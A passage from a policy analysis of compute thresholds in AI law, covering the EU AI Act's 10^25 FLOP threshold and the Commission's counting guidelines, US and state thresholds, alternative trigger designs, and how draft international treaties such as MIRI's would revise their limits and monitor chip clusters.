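The Commission has changed what the threshold covers in practice, without changing the number, by issuing guidelines on how to count compute. Under these guidelines, providers should generally include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, within some important limits.

| Counts towards 10^25 FLOP | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
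| Generating private synthetic data, including samples later thrown away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training earlier models whose weights go into the new one | Training a larger model whose outputs teach the new one |
| | Research experiments that only teach the staff something |

Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has produced. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 samples counts toward the threshold.

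The last entry in the table's third row gives the EU's current rule on distillation. A company that trains a small model on the private outputs of a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train must count the computation that produced those outputs, but not the 10^26 FLOP used to train the original model. This keeps students and small firms out of the strictest rules, but it means the Commission must rely on designation when a distilled model turns out to be dangerous.

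The 10^25 FLOP threshold counts all operations equally, whatever the bit length of the numbers, unlike TPP, the US measure for chips. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training on H100s can therefore reach the threshold in roughly half the time.

The guidelines also allow a margin of error of 30% on a provider's estimate. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The same could happen with any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25. The margin is reasonable for a forecast made before training, but it makes the threshold less exact than it appears in the law.

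A company that modifies another company's model generally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate that figure and the original model carries systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Later changes by the original developer count as part of the same model.

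The Commission can rewrite its guidelines on general-purpose AI models without giving Parliament or the Council a chance to object. It consulted the public from 22 April to 22 May 2025, showed a version to member states on 30 June and published the final guidelines on 18 July. The working paper had suggested that a model probably counted as general-purpose at 10^22 FLOP, but the final guidelines raised the figure to 10^23, as a comparison in the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) shows. The Commission explained that its examples below 10^23 were research models from non-commercial groups and did not represent the models the Act was meant to cover.

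A draft is easier to change than a law, and the guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission says it will enforce the Act based on the guidelines, so a company that counts compute differently risks enforcement action.

### Why the number is still 10^25

Companies asked for a higher threshold before the duties applied. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry response to the 2025 consultation, called for 10^26 FLOP, ideally by 2 August 2025. It argued that 10^25 was too blunt and would cover less capable models than those legislators meant to regulate. To meet that date, the Commission would have had to adopt the change within about ten days of the consultation opening, unless Parliament and the Council had agreed to shorten their three-month objection period.

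In the industry response, companies accepted compute as the best available proxy for now, but wanted the option of relying on capability tests instead. They also acknowledged that a compute threshold can miss models that perform well with relatively little compute. This supports a lower threshold or more designations, but the companies asked for neither.

France and Germany were also pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, a report for the regulatory news service MLex. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned about the technology's dangers, supported revising the threshold together with a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025 about an update, and wanted to keep the matter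 separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

The Commission also had technical advice from a pool of experts that its Joint Research Centre ran from September 2024 to June 2025. The pool produced six reports, including one on training compute thresholds (JRC 2025). In the collection published in October 2025, Erben and colleagues recommended that regulators and expert groups assess the threshold continuously, with regular review periods that would have supplied the timetable Article 51(3) lacks.

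In February 2026 the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises an MLex report on an internal note. The first priority was procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, including fines. The items the Commission had moved down the list included work on the criteria for systemic risk. LexisNexis points out that the Commission can decide when to adopt such measures if the law sets no date for them.

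Two months later the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Bertuzzi wrote that the threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. He also saw a tension between adapting the rules and keeping them predictable. A threshold that might change in either direction makes it harder for a company planning a training run to know which rules will apply when the run finishes.

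The European Parliament and the Council could have changed the compute threshold when they amended the AI Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but they left Article 51 unchanged. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, and amended Article 97 to add other delegated powers. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July 2026, less than eight months later. Throughout this ordinary legislative procedure, the Commission was still considering whether to change the threshold by delegated act, which is meant to be quicker.

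The consolidated AI Act of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and there is no sign that the Commission has adopted a change since. If the Commission adopted one in December 2026, the new threshold would normally take effect in March 2027, or in June 2027 if Parliament or the Council asked for more time.

The Commission has not published a full explanation, so the reasons given here are partly guesswork. It still has much work to finish under the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, notes that most technical standards for high-risk systems are still in development and that the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models. The rebuttal procedure also makes a low threshold less of a problem. Any new number would be contentious. Raising the threshold to 10^26 in mid-2025, for example, would have excluded nearly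 all the models then known to exceed it, which could have looked like deregulation on behalf of French and German companies.

If the compute threshold stays fixed, rules that legislators wrote for a handful of companies will cover more companies each year, though no one has voted for the expansion. The European Commission has not defended the current threshold on safety grounds, although people who worry about dangerous models may welcome the wider coverage.

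### The American executive order of 2023

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, set a threshold of 10^26 operations. Companies training or planning to train a model with more computation than that had to tell the federal government about the training, their security measures and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order also covered computing clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second.

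Only the Commerce Department had to act for these numbers to change. The order required it to define the technical conditions for reporting, after consulting other parts of the government, and to update them regularly as needed. The numbers in the order applied until the department defined those conditions. Changes required no vote in Congress and no waiting period, unlike under the old controls on exported computers.

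In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting rule. The proposal kept the threshold for models at 10^26 operations but raised the connection speed in the definition of a large cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The bureau had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after President Biden signed it.

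10^26 operations may well have been the right threshold for those fifteen months, since few if any companies had reached it. Its weakness was its legal basis, because a threshold that one official can update without Congress usually rests on authority that the next president can withdraw just as easily. The government also dropped the export control on model weights, which used the same number, before any company had to comply with it.

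### California and New York

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have let a state agency revise its compute threshold. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. From 1 January 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute figure by regulation and updated it each year, with approval from a new nine-member board. The legislature kept the $100 million figure in the statute, so the agency could not have extended the law to small developers by lowering the compute threshold.

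Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The power to revise the compute figure would have helped keep that figure up to date, but it would not have met his objection, because the bill's cost condition would still have excluded cheap models.

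A year later Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, and puts extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. No agency can change these numbers. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how the legislature should update the definitions.

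The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how complicated the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. It must also take account of federal and international thresholds. These criteria are more specific than the Commission's duty under Article 51(3). The department's recommendations do not bind the legislature. Ordinary Californian statutes take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass, so a change recommended in the department's first report would probably apply from January 2028 at the earliest.

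New York's legislature also set its thresholds by statute in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. That version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million. It also covered models distilled from one of these if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The EU guidelines would leave such distilled models to designation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53.

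| Law | Compute threshold | Who may change it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Unchanged since 2024 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 | Commerce Department | Unchanged until Trump revoked the order |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26, plus cost | State agency, from 2027 | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Legislature, after yearly recommendations | First recommendations due by 1 January 2027 |
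| New York RAISE Act, as passed | 10^26, plus cost | Legislature | Signed with amendments |

### Why a quick procedure can go unused

The European Commission and the US Commerce Department, the two bodies with the quickest procedures, both left their compute thresholds unchanged, though both have revised other technology controls. The Commission updated the EU's dual-use control list by delegated act six times between September 2021 and July 2026. The Commerce Department rewrote its limits on AI chips within about a year of introducing them.

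In both of those cases, something outside the office prompted a decision. The supplier regimes agree on changes every year, and the EU list is visibly out of date until the Commission adopts them. Nvidia was openly selling chips in China that it had designed to fit the American limits, so officials could see the harm in waiting. A compute threshold, by contrast, goes out of date gradually, and companies that it wrongly covers can ask for relief one at a time. The public is unlikely to notice a dangerous model below the threshold until it causes harm.

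A power to revise a compute threshold is much more useful when the law also requires regular reviews. California officials must review the state's threshold every year but cannot change it. The European Commission can change the EU threshold but does not have to review it on a fixed schedule. EU legislators could correct this by extending the yearly review of high-risk uses to the compute threshold and requiring the Commission to publish its reasons whenever it decides to keep the number.

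## Triggers designed to need fewer revisions

The European Commission has not used its power to change the 10^25 FLOP threshold, which shows the risk of laws that work only if somebody keeps updating them. Drafters have tried several ways to make triggers last longer, or to limit the damage when nobody revises them.

### A general prohibition behind the list

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans far more than its schedules list. Article II counts all toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". Specialists call this rule the general-purpose criterion. A waterworks can legally hold tonnes of chlorine, but anyone who loads chlorine into a shell to poison people has made a chemical weapon. The ban has therefore covered the use of Novichok agents as weapons since the convention entered into force in 1997, although Schedule 1 did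 not list them until 2020.

A rule based on what a chemical is for doesn't need updating when a chemist invents a new poison. But inspectors can't tell from it which laboratories to visit, so declarations and inspections still depend on the schedules of chemicals.

The criterion is also hard to enforce after an attack. After Alexei Navalny was poisoned with an unlisted agent in August 2020, Russia first proposed a visit by OPCW experts. The Director-General repeatedly confirmed that a team was ready, but the visit never took place. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other parties sent Russia formal questions. Kelle, who gives this account, recommended that the parties consider reaffirming and clarifying the criterion at their 2023 review conference.

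The closest equivalent in AI law is a general duty of care. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes one in SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes that cause mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. However, the duty covered only developers of models above the bill's compute and cost thresholds, so an outdated threshold would have weakened the duty too. The chemical convention avoids this problem by applying its ban to everyone and using its schedules mainly for declarations and inspections. An AI law could similarly apply a duty of care to all developers and use a compute threshold only for reporting and testing. That duty could not depend on intent, though, because the developer of a dangerous general-purpose model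 usually intends no harm.

### Controls based on use and user

Export law has a similar backstop in catch-all controls. Under the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, an exporter who is aware that an unlisted product is meant for a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon must notify the national authority, which decides whether the sale needs a licence. The authority can also tell an exporter that a particular sale needs a licence. US rules likewise depend on what the exporter knows and count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a company cannot protect itself by failing to ask about the end use.

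A catch-all puts much of the work on exporters. An engineer can compare a product with a list's published parameters once, but a catch-all requires the company to investigate each customer, and the company may break the law if it ignores warning signs.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have involved cloud companies in this work. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the text, a cloud company helping to train a model covered by the rule for a customer based outside the United States and its close partner countries would have been expected to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. *The Parting Blow*, a commentary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, warned that this might vastly expand export law, because it could reach training services sold inside the United States to American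 subsidiaries of foreign companies.

Catch-all controls work badly against a buyer who lies or uses a front company. They work even worse for AI models than for machine tools, because a buyer can copy a model's weights and pass them on in minutes, so the first customer's intentions are a poor guide to the last one's.

Some critics of compute thresholds want domestic AI law to depend on use too. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context Not Compute Is the Key to AI Governance* argues that a small model in a sensitive setting can do as much harm as a large general-purpose one, and that regulators should look at the proposed use and the training data. That is a fair point about hiring or lending. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that use-based laws can cover far too much. They cite HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025, which covered any AI decision with a material effect on access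 to a job or service. A small business that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Users also can't do much about a flaw that arises in training, such as a tendency to deceive them.

### Thresholds set by formula

A threshold set by a formula can move without a new decision. GovAI examined one tied to the largest training run so far. At the start of each three-month period, the regulator would find the largest existing model and cover any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute.

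Suppose the largest known run is Grok-3's 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The threshold is then 4.6 × 10^25, and a new model trained with 10^26 FLOP is covered. If the largest run grows fivefold in a year, to 2.3 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 2.3 × 10^26, and an identical model trained that year is exempt.

This formula would keep the regulator's workload roughly constant. In GovAI's median forecast, it covers 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, though the range for 2028 is 7 to 35. The forecast's median totals imply that a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover about 22 new models in 2025 and about 48 in 2028.

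*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that the EU's focus on the most advanced models implies a threshold that moves with the frontier, which this formula would provide. But like any rising threshold, it exempts models that are still dangerous. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which developers often keep secret. And a single run of 10^28 FLOP by one company, even a wasteful one, would raise the threshold to 10^27 for everyone and exempt most of that company's rivals.

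A scheduled reduction works in the opposite direction. If the law divides a threshold of 10^25 FLOP by three every year, it falls to 3.3 × 10^24 after one year, 1.1 × 10^24 after two and 3.7 × 10^23 after three. Companies know every value in advance, and nobody has to measure anything.

The schedule's weakness is that its chosen rate may be wrong. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, the threshold should be 10^22 after three years, so the scheduled figure is 37 times too high, though a fixed threshold would be 1,000 times too high. If the compute needed falls by a factor of only 1.6 a year, the threshold should be 2.4 × 10^24. The schedule would be too low by a factor of 6.6, while a fixed threshold would be too high by a factor of only 4.1. A schedule therefore still needs a correction procedure, though it will probably need correcting less often than a fixed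 threshold.

The Diffusion Rule contained a schedule of this sort for chips. According to ArentFox Schiff's table, approved data-centre companies from countries in the rule's middle tier could each accumulate up to 633 million TPP in any one country by the first quarter of 2025, and the limit rose to 5,064 million in 2027. That is an increase from about 40,000 H100 chips to 320,000. The government abandoned the rule before anyone could see whether the schedule matched the market.

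### The open-weight exemption

The same rule controlled the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but it exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights). The effective threshold would therefore rise as open-weight models improved. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when they could download a better one for free. Wassenaar's members follow similar logic when they drop items that buyers can get elsewhere.

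The rule converted this comparison into compute. Officials or the exporter had to estimate how many operations it would take to train a model as capable as the best open-weight one, judged by a combination of widely used benchmarks. If the estimate was 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would need no licence, even though it exceeded the written threshold. Developers could also train the open model further, using up to a quarter as much compute again, or 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, without making the resulting model subject to controls.

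No open-weight model was known to have passed 10^26 FLOP when the bureau issued the rule in January 2025, but the exemption would probably have expanded quickly. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that open-weight models catch up with closed ones within a few months, so the control would have protected each new model for about that long. An export control may be unable to achieve more once an equivalent is freely available, but it does not reduce the danger of the capability itself.

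Under the exemption, a company, even a foreign one, could also have loosened the US control by publishing a strong model. An American company could have done so to free its own slightly weaker closed models. The exemption would also have been hard for exporters to apply. They could classify a model themselves, using guidance from the bureau or technical opinions from the AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department, or ask the bureau to do it, but ArentFox Schiff expected some of them to find the comparison between models very difficult.

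### Expiry and review dates

Legislators can limit how long a threshold stays in force instead of predicting how technology will change. If the right threshold changes by a factor of r each year and they can accept an error of up to a factor of E, they need to review it within ln E / ln r years. With a tolerance of 10, a threshold meant to follow fivefold annual growth in training runs lasts about 17 months. One meant to follow a threefold annual fall in the compute needed for a capability lasts about 25 months, or 12 months if the fall is tenfold. The five-year term of the Commission's power under the AI Act is too long by any of these measures.

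A mandatory review date makes officials consider the threshold but doesn't require them to change it, as with California's yearly recommendations. Officials can also miss the date, as the European Commission did with its criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals, although a fixed deadline makes it easier to sue them.

An expiry date is stronger because the provision lapses if officials do nothing. The United States kept the flight-control software entry after Wassenaar dropped it but gave it an end date, which it then had to extend. The Diffusion Rule's general chip quotas for countries also covered only 2025 to 2027, a period BIS specified "to provide predictability". Companies could plan for three years, and officials would have had to choose new figures for 2028.

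If a duty ends when its compute threshold is not renewed, companies that dislike the duty can escape it by delaying the decision. This would be especially risky in a body that decides by consensus, because a single member could abolish a control by refusing to renew it. Legislators could instead provide that an unrenewed threshold of 10^25 FLOP drops to 10^24, which would give companies that want a higher threshold a reason to press for a decision on time. A default of 10^26 would put the pressure on those who want stricter rules.

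### Capability, spending and company size

A trigger based on measured capability would not become outdated as algorithms improve, because it would cover a dangerous model no matter how little compute was used to train it. A common objection is that nobody can test a model before it exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a model's abilities are hardest to establish during training, which is when some of the worst risks may arise. They also argue that companies would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one would bring them under regulation.

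The timing objection is weaker for rules about release. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of openness for model weights and bases each release decision on demonstrated safety and the risk in context. At that stage, the developer has a finished model to test and can still withhold the weights. Developers still have an incentive to test badly unless the law requires tests of every model that meets some other trigger, such as a compute threshold.

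Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their illustrative text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They suggest that legislators could instead count only spending on compute, or combine several tests. US law already regulates many banks and insurers based on the characteristics of the firm, because their products change quickly. California's SB 53 relies partly on a company trigger, in the form of a revenue test.

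A company trigger lets regulators avoid some difficult questions about what counts as training. For example, if a model keeps learning after release, a compute threshold might have to count everything its customers do with it as training. A company trigger also covers small but capable models from large developers, such as OpenAI's o1-mini of 2024, which almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. It can also cover risks that no single model creates, such as a company's failure to protect a valuable algorithm from spies.

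Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need fewer changes than a compute threshold, since leading companies change more slowly than their models. The list of leading companies does seem to change slowly, but their budgets may not. A developer spending $100 million a year would pass $1 billion in about 22 months if its spending grew 3.5-fold a year, as frontier training costs have.

Cheap imitation is a more serious problem for company triggers. The RAND study *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) explains that once a developer has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. If that cost starts at $500 million and falls threefold a year, it is about $19 million after three years. A company could then reproduce the capability while staying far below a $1 billion threshold. Company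 triggers therefore suit rules about new risks at the frontier, but not rules meant to prevent everyone from acquiring an existing dangerous capability.

### How the designs compare

The table assumes that developers or exporters try to find out in advance whether a rule will apply to them, and that some want to avoid it.

| Design | Predictability | Ease of checking | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
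| General prohibition | Clear for obvious misuse, vague elsewhere | Hard before any harm occurs | High, with no number to stay below |
| Catch-all control | Low, because it depends on the customer | Hard, because officials must prove what the exporter knew | Moderate, because buyers can use front companies |
| Fraction of the largest run | Good for a few months | Depends on what rivals disclose | Moderate, because one huge run raises it |
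| Scheduled reduction | High | Same as a fixed threshold | Same as a fixed threshold |
| Open-weight exemption | Low | Hard, because it compares capabilities | Low, because one release can raise it |
| Expiring threshold | High until the end date | Same as a fixed threshold | Depends on what happens without renewal |
| Measured capability | Low before training | Hard until the model exists | Low, if developers control the tests |
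| Company spending | High | Fairly easy from audited accounts | Moderate, because firms can split up or relabel costs |

Compute remains one of the easier things to check. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that a company is very unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a frontier model and then lie to the government about it. Honest companies can still choose favourable ways to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) criticises guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that would exclude repeated computations and abandoned branches of development. It warns that developers could use such exclusions to hide much of their work from regulators. A trigger based on spending has the same problem, since a company can dispute which salaries and chips count as AI research spending.

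The scheduled reduction looks best in the table only because no column measures whether the threshold is set at the right level. Legislators can limit that weakness by applying the law when a developer passes either a compute threshold or a spending threshold. Such a law would still cover a large company's efficient small models after the compute threshold had gone out of date. Requiring a model to pass both a compute and a cost threshold, as SB 1047 did, exempts cheap models.

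## Proposals to let an international AI body change its own thresholds

No international body sets a compute threshold yet, so none of these designs has been tested in a dispute between states. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation. Several researchers have drafted treaties with procedures for changing the threshold, and some are specific enough to test against a hypothetical crisis.

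*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) gives the most detailed text, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. It defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

### Three limits and two bodies

The November 2025 draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need advance approval, and smaller runs are unrestricted. Further training of models that existed before the agreement is limited to 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many have published weights, so governments cannot stop people from using them, but the authors think governments can stop large modifications.

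To get approval, a developer must provide its training code, an estimate of the compute and supervised access to its data. One American and one Chinese inspector, both physically present at the site, must then agree in writing. The run may use only techniques on an approved list. Compute is the number of operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so an 8-bit operation counts as one operation and a 32-bit operation counts as two.

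MIRI estimates that a training run at the 10^24 FLOP limit would cost around a million dollars. It admits that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, so the limit is a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement starts.

Two bodies run the agreement. The Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, decides by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body does the daily work under a Director-General, whom the Council appoints for four years and can recall. Scher and colleagues kept the Council small because an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer states must consent.

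### How the limits change

Article IV lets the technical body change the training thresholds, using the procedure in Article III. Much of its evidence would come from tests under Article XIII, which permits them on any model that a developer has declared and trained within the limits. If models trained with 10^23 FLOP began to match older ones that took 10^24, the body's staff could see this in the test results. The draft also bans research that makes frontier AI more capable or cheaper to train, which should slow such gains. But Scher and colleagues expect some progress to continue, including better ways of prompting old models.

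Under Article XIV, the technical body can change definitions and methods, subject to a veto by any Council member. Changes to the purpose of an article or to the governing structure need an amendment, which takes effect once the Council members agree. Other parties may recommend amendments but do not vote on or ratify them. All parties can attend a review conference every three years.

The draft is somewhat unclear about whether the technical body can make routine changes itself. In Article III the technical body "proposes" changes, while in Articles IV and XIV it makes them, subject to veto. If the second reading is right, a new threshold stands unless a member vetoes it. But the draft sets no deadline for the veto, so a developer could not tell when the threshold had become final.

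The emergency procedure is clearer. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General may immediately change the training thresholds, the size at which chip clusters need monitoring, and the boundaries of banned research. A change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and any member can block approval. An American interim final rule, by contrast, normally stays in force until the agency replaces it.

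The emergency clause covers changes in either direction, though it is hard to imagine an emergency that calls for a higher limit. It also does not specify whether the Director-General may reissue a lapsed change for another thirty days. If so, a Director-General could keep a change in force indefinitely despite a veto.

### The earlier web draft

MIRI's earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft has nearly the same thresholds but a much larger governing body, modelled on UN institutions. Its fifteen-member Council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten others that the parties elect for two-year terms.

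The Director-General has the same thirty-day emergency power. When a technical change comes before the Council, members have 24 hours to seek consensus, after which a majority of those present and voting decides. A change needs eight votes if all fifteen members vote, and six at the minimum attendance of ten. The United States or China could therefore lose a vote on a limit that binds its own companies.

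The web draft's two rules for amendments are hard to reconcile. Paragraph 4 of *Article XIV* requires every party to accept an amendment to the main text, while under paragraph 5 a proposal that the Council recommends passes if no party rejects it within 90 days. The intent is probably to count silence as acceptance once the Council has made a recommendation, a rule that the Chemical Weapons Convention reserves for technical changes. Unlike that convention, the web draft provides no vote after an objection, so one state could presumably defeat an amendment.

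| | Web draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Fifteen states | United States and China at first |
| Technical change | Majority vote | Technical body decides, any Council member can veto |
| Emergency change after thirty days | Lapses without a majority | Lapses without every member's approval |
| Amendment | All parties accept, or none rejects within 90 days | Council members agree |
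| No reply to a request to train between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Approved after 30 days, unless the agency takes more time | Run may not start |

The last row shows a change in the default. Under the web draft, training goes ahead if the agency is slow, whereas under the later draft a delay by the inspector stops it.

### One veto on day 31

Suppose a new training method cuts the compute needed for a dangerous capability tenfold, so that a run of 10^24 FLOP is no longer safe. The technical body discovers this while testing a declared model. The Director-General lowers the limit to 10^23 FLOP the same day, and the new limit binds everyone for thirty days.

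On day 31, the change needs the Council's approval. If China supports it and the United States refuses, or vice versa, the limit returns to 10^24 operations. A cluster of 1,000 H100s, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, could then complete a run of that size in 29 days.

The draft has a second safeguard, though, which reduces the harm this veto can do. Every run above 10^22 FLOP still needs written approval from both countries' inspectors. The state that wanted the lower limit can tell its inspectors to refuse any run above 10^23, even on the other state's territory, and the new method would not be on the approved list. The stricter state would in practice get its way, but the other might retaliate by refusing runs too.

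A veto would do more damage if the advance were larger. If 10^22 FLOP became dangerous, the Director-General would have to lower the threshold for monitoring, perhaps to 10^21. Once that change lapsed, runs just below 10^22 would again need no permission and would have no inspector present who could block them.

If an emergency change stands until the Council reverses it, a state that prefers the lower limit could keep it in place by withholding its consent, because the Council acts by consensus. A veto that protects the stricter limit suits a treaty meant to prevent an irreversible disaster much better than one that protects the looser limit.

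It would also give the Director-General great power. With the support of a single Council member, the Director-General could lower the limits repeatedly, and the other member could not force a recall, since that also takes consensus. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to agree to that. The web draft's majority rule avoids both problems, but only if the two countries accept that they may be outvoted.

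A more modest change would be to extend the emergency period from thirty days to six months. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its Director-General sixty days just to evaluate a proposal. Six months would give both governments time to repeat the tests before deciding, and a state that still disagreed could let the change lapse.

### Sixteen chips and two years

The limits on training also depend on a threshold for cluster size. The November 2025 draft requires any cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. Smaller clusters can operate outside these facilities, so the drafters had to check how much training their owners could do.

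The draft correctly gives the time sixteen H100s need to reach 10^22 FLOP as 7.3 days, and to reach 10^24 as two years. At 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second each, the chips together perform 1.58 × 10^16 a second, so they reach the lower figure in about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, and the higher one in 731 days. MIRI elsewhere gives 730 days for the higher figure.

The calculation assumes the chips run at full 16-bit speed. Scher and colleagues get the same result from 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic.

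| Useful operations per chip per second | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 trillion | 18 days | 181 days | 5 years |
| 989 trillion (the draft's assumption) | 7 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 1,979 trillion (8-bit, full speed) | 4 days | 37 days | 1 year |

The middle column is a weak point. Under the draft's own assumption, the owner of an unmonitored cluster could reach the 10^23 limit for further training of older models in about ten weeks, which makes it a feasible project. Two years would be long enough to discourage most people and would give others time to notice.

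The thresholds also depend on one another. If the Director-General lowered the main limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, the same sixteen H100 chips could exceed it in 73 days. To restore the two-year margin, the monitored cluster size would have to fall to 1.6 H100s. The emergency power extends to cluster size, but a threshold that low would cover ordinary workstations with two AI chips.

Finding such small clusters is harder still. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 100,000 chips to be easy to find, and think those with 10,000 probably would be too. They are unsure about 1,000 and think detection may become quite difficult below 100. They chose a limit of sixteen partly because lower limits would be increasingly infeasible, though they accept that it might have to fall to eight.

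Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, studied how enforcement weakens as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. They divide the task into keeping monitored chips from misuse, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They argue that the first remains workable at low thresholds because inspectors watch known facilities, and the second because few companies make advanced chips. Finding hidden chips fails first, because satellites reliably spot facilities that use more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. They report that Epoch AI had located buildings holding only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it had traced 15.7 million to their owners.

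If governments track every new chip, they have to find only the old ones, which matter less as they age and fail. But that takes years, and the threshold may fall sooner. The technical body could lower it in a day without anyone being able to enforce the new limit.

### What other proposals provide

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier treaty text, also bans AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and requires regulation from 10^21. Its parties would meet at least once a year to review the ban's threshold, which Miotti expects to fall as algorithms improve. A future international agency would adjust both thresholds and could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

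The agency does not exist when the treaty takes effect, because the parties promise only to negotiate its creation in good faith. Until it exists, the parties can review the thresholds every year, but the text has no voting rule for the conference and no amendment clause. *Taking control* (2023), a related set of proposals, likewise has signatories meet at least once a year to discuss changing the threshold, but does not explain how they would decide.

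Miotti's treaty also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations and gives no conversion for other formats, while most developers train with 16-bit or shorter numbers. Read literally, the definition would exclude most of the computation in a modern training run, so the parties might need to revise it before debating the threshold.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would require audits above a compute threshold instead of banning development outright. National AI safety institutes would set the threshold, including its initial value, and could add measures other than compute. These institutes have the right expertise and already test frontier models. But the proposal does not explain how they would reach a joint decision, when a new threshold would become binding, or whether a government could reject it. China, one of the two essential members, would also have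 no obvious representative. Scholefield and colleagues note that it has no official national institute, only five institutions that share similar functions.

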